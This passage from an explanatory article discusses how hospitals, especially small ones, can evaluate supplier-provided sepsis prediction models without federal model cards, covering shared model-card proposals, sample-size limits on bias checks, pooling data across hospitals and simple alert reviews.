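Negotiating separately is also wasteful when hundreds of hospitals use the same sepsis model, because one standard document could answer most of their questions. Without it, each hospital may ask for different facts, which makes suppliers hard to compare. AMIA suggests a central public collection of model cards. In The Regulatory Review, Craige proposes machine-readable cards, with a new version for each update. AMIA also warns that developers may start charging extra for features that certification no longer requires, which would hurt small providers most.

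### What a small hospital can do

Small hospitals depend heavily on the company that supplies their electronic health records. Chang and colleagues found that 90% of critical access hospitals with predictive tools used some from that supplier, compared with 77% of other hospitals. Only 23% of independent hospitals with predictive tools had built any themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals in health systems. The federal model cards covered the supplier's tools, so without them these hospitals lose information about the products they use most.

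Even with expert staff, a small hospital would have too few patients for some tests. Suppose it has 1,000 stays a year and 4% involve sepsis, as in Michigan. If an alert catches 24 of the 40 cases, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. If ten of the 40 patients belong to a minority group, the margin for that group is about 30 points, so the hospital could miss a large bias or see one that isn't there.

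Twenty such hospitals could pool their results to get 800 cases, including 200 from the minority group, which would reduce the margins of error to about three and seven points. They would have to use the same version of the model and the same definition of sepsis, which a shared supplier or a state hospital association could help arrange. Nong and colleagues also recommend public programmes that give hospitals technical support and evaluation tools.

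A hospital can do some checks without a data scientist. A nurse or doctor could review 100 consecutive alerts and count how many of the patients had sepsis. If 13 did, the true share would probably be within seven percentage points of 13%, which is precise enough to judge whether the alerts will overwhelm staff. Reviewing the 40 sepsis cases from the past year would show which ones the alert missed. Before buying, the hospital could ask the supplier for results from hospitals of similar size and talk to staff there. If the supplier has no such results and the hospital can't run these checks, it can leave the tool off, though it would lose any early warnings the tool might have given.
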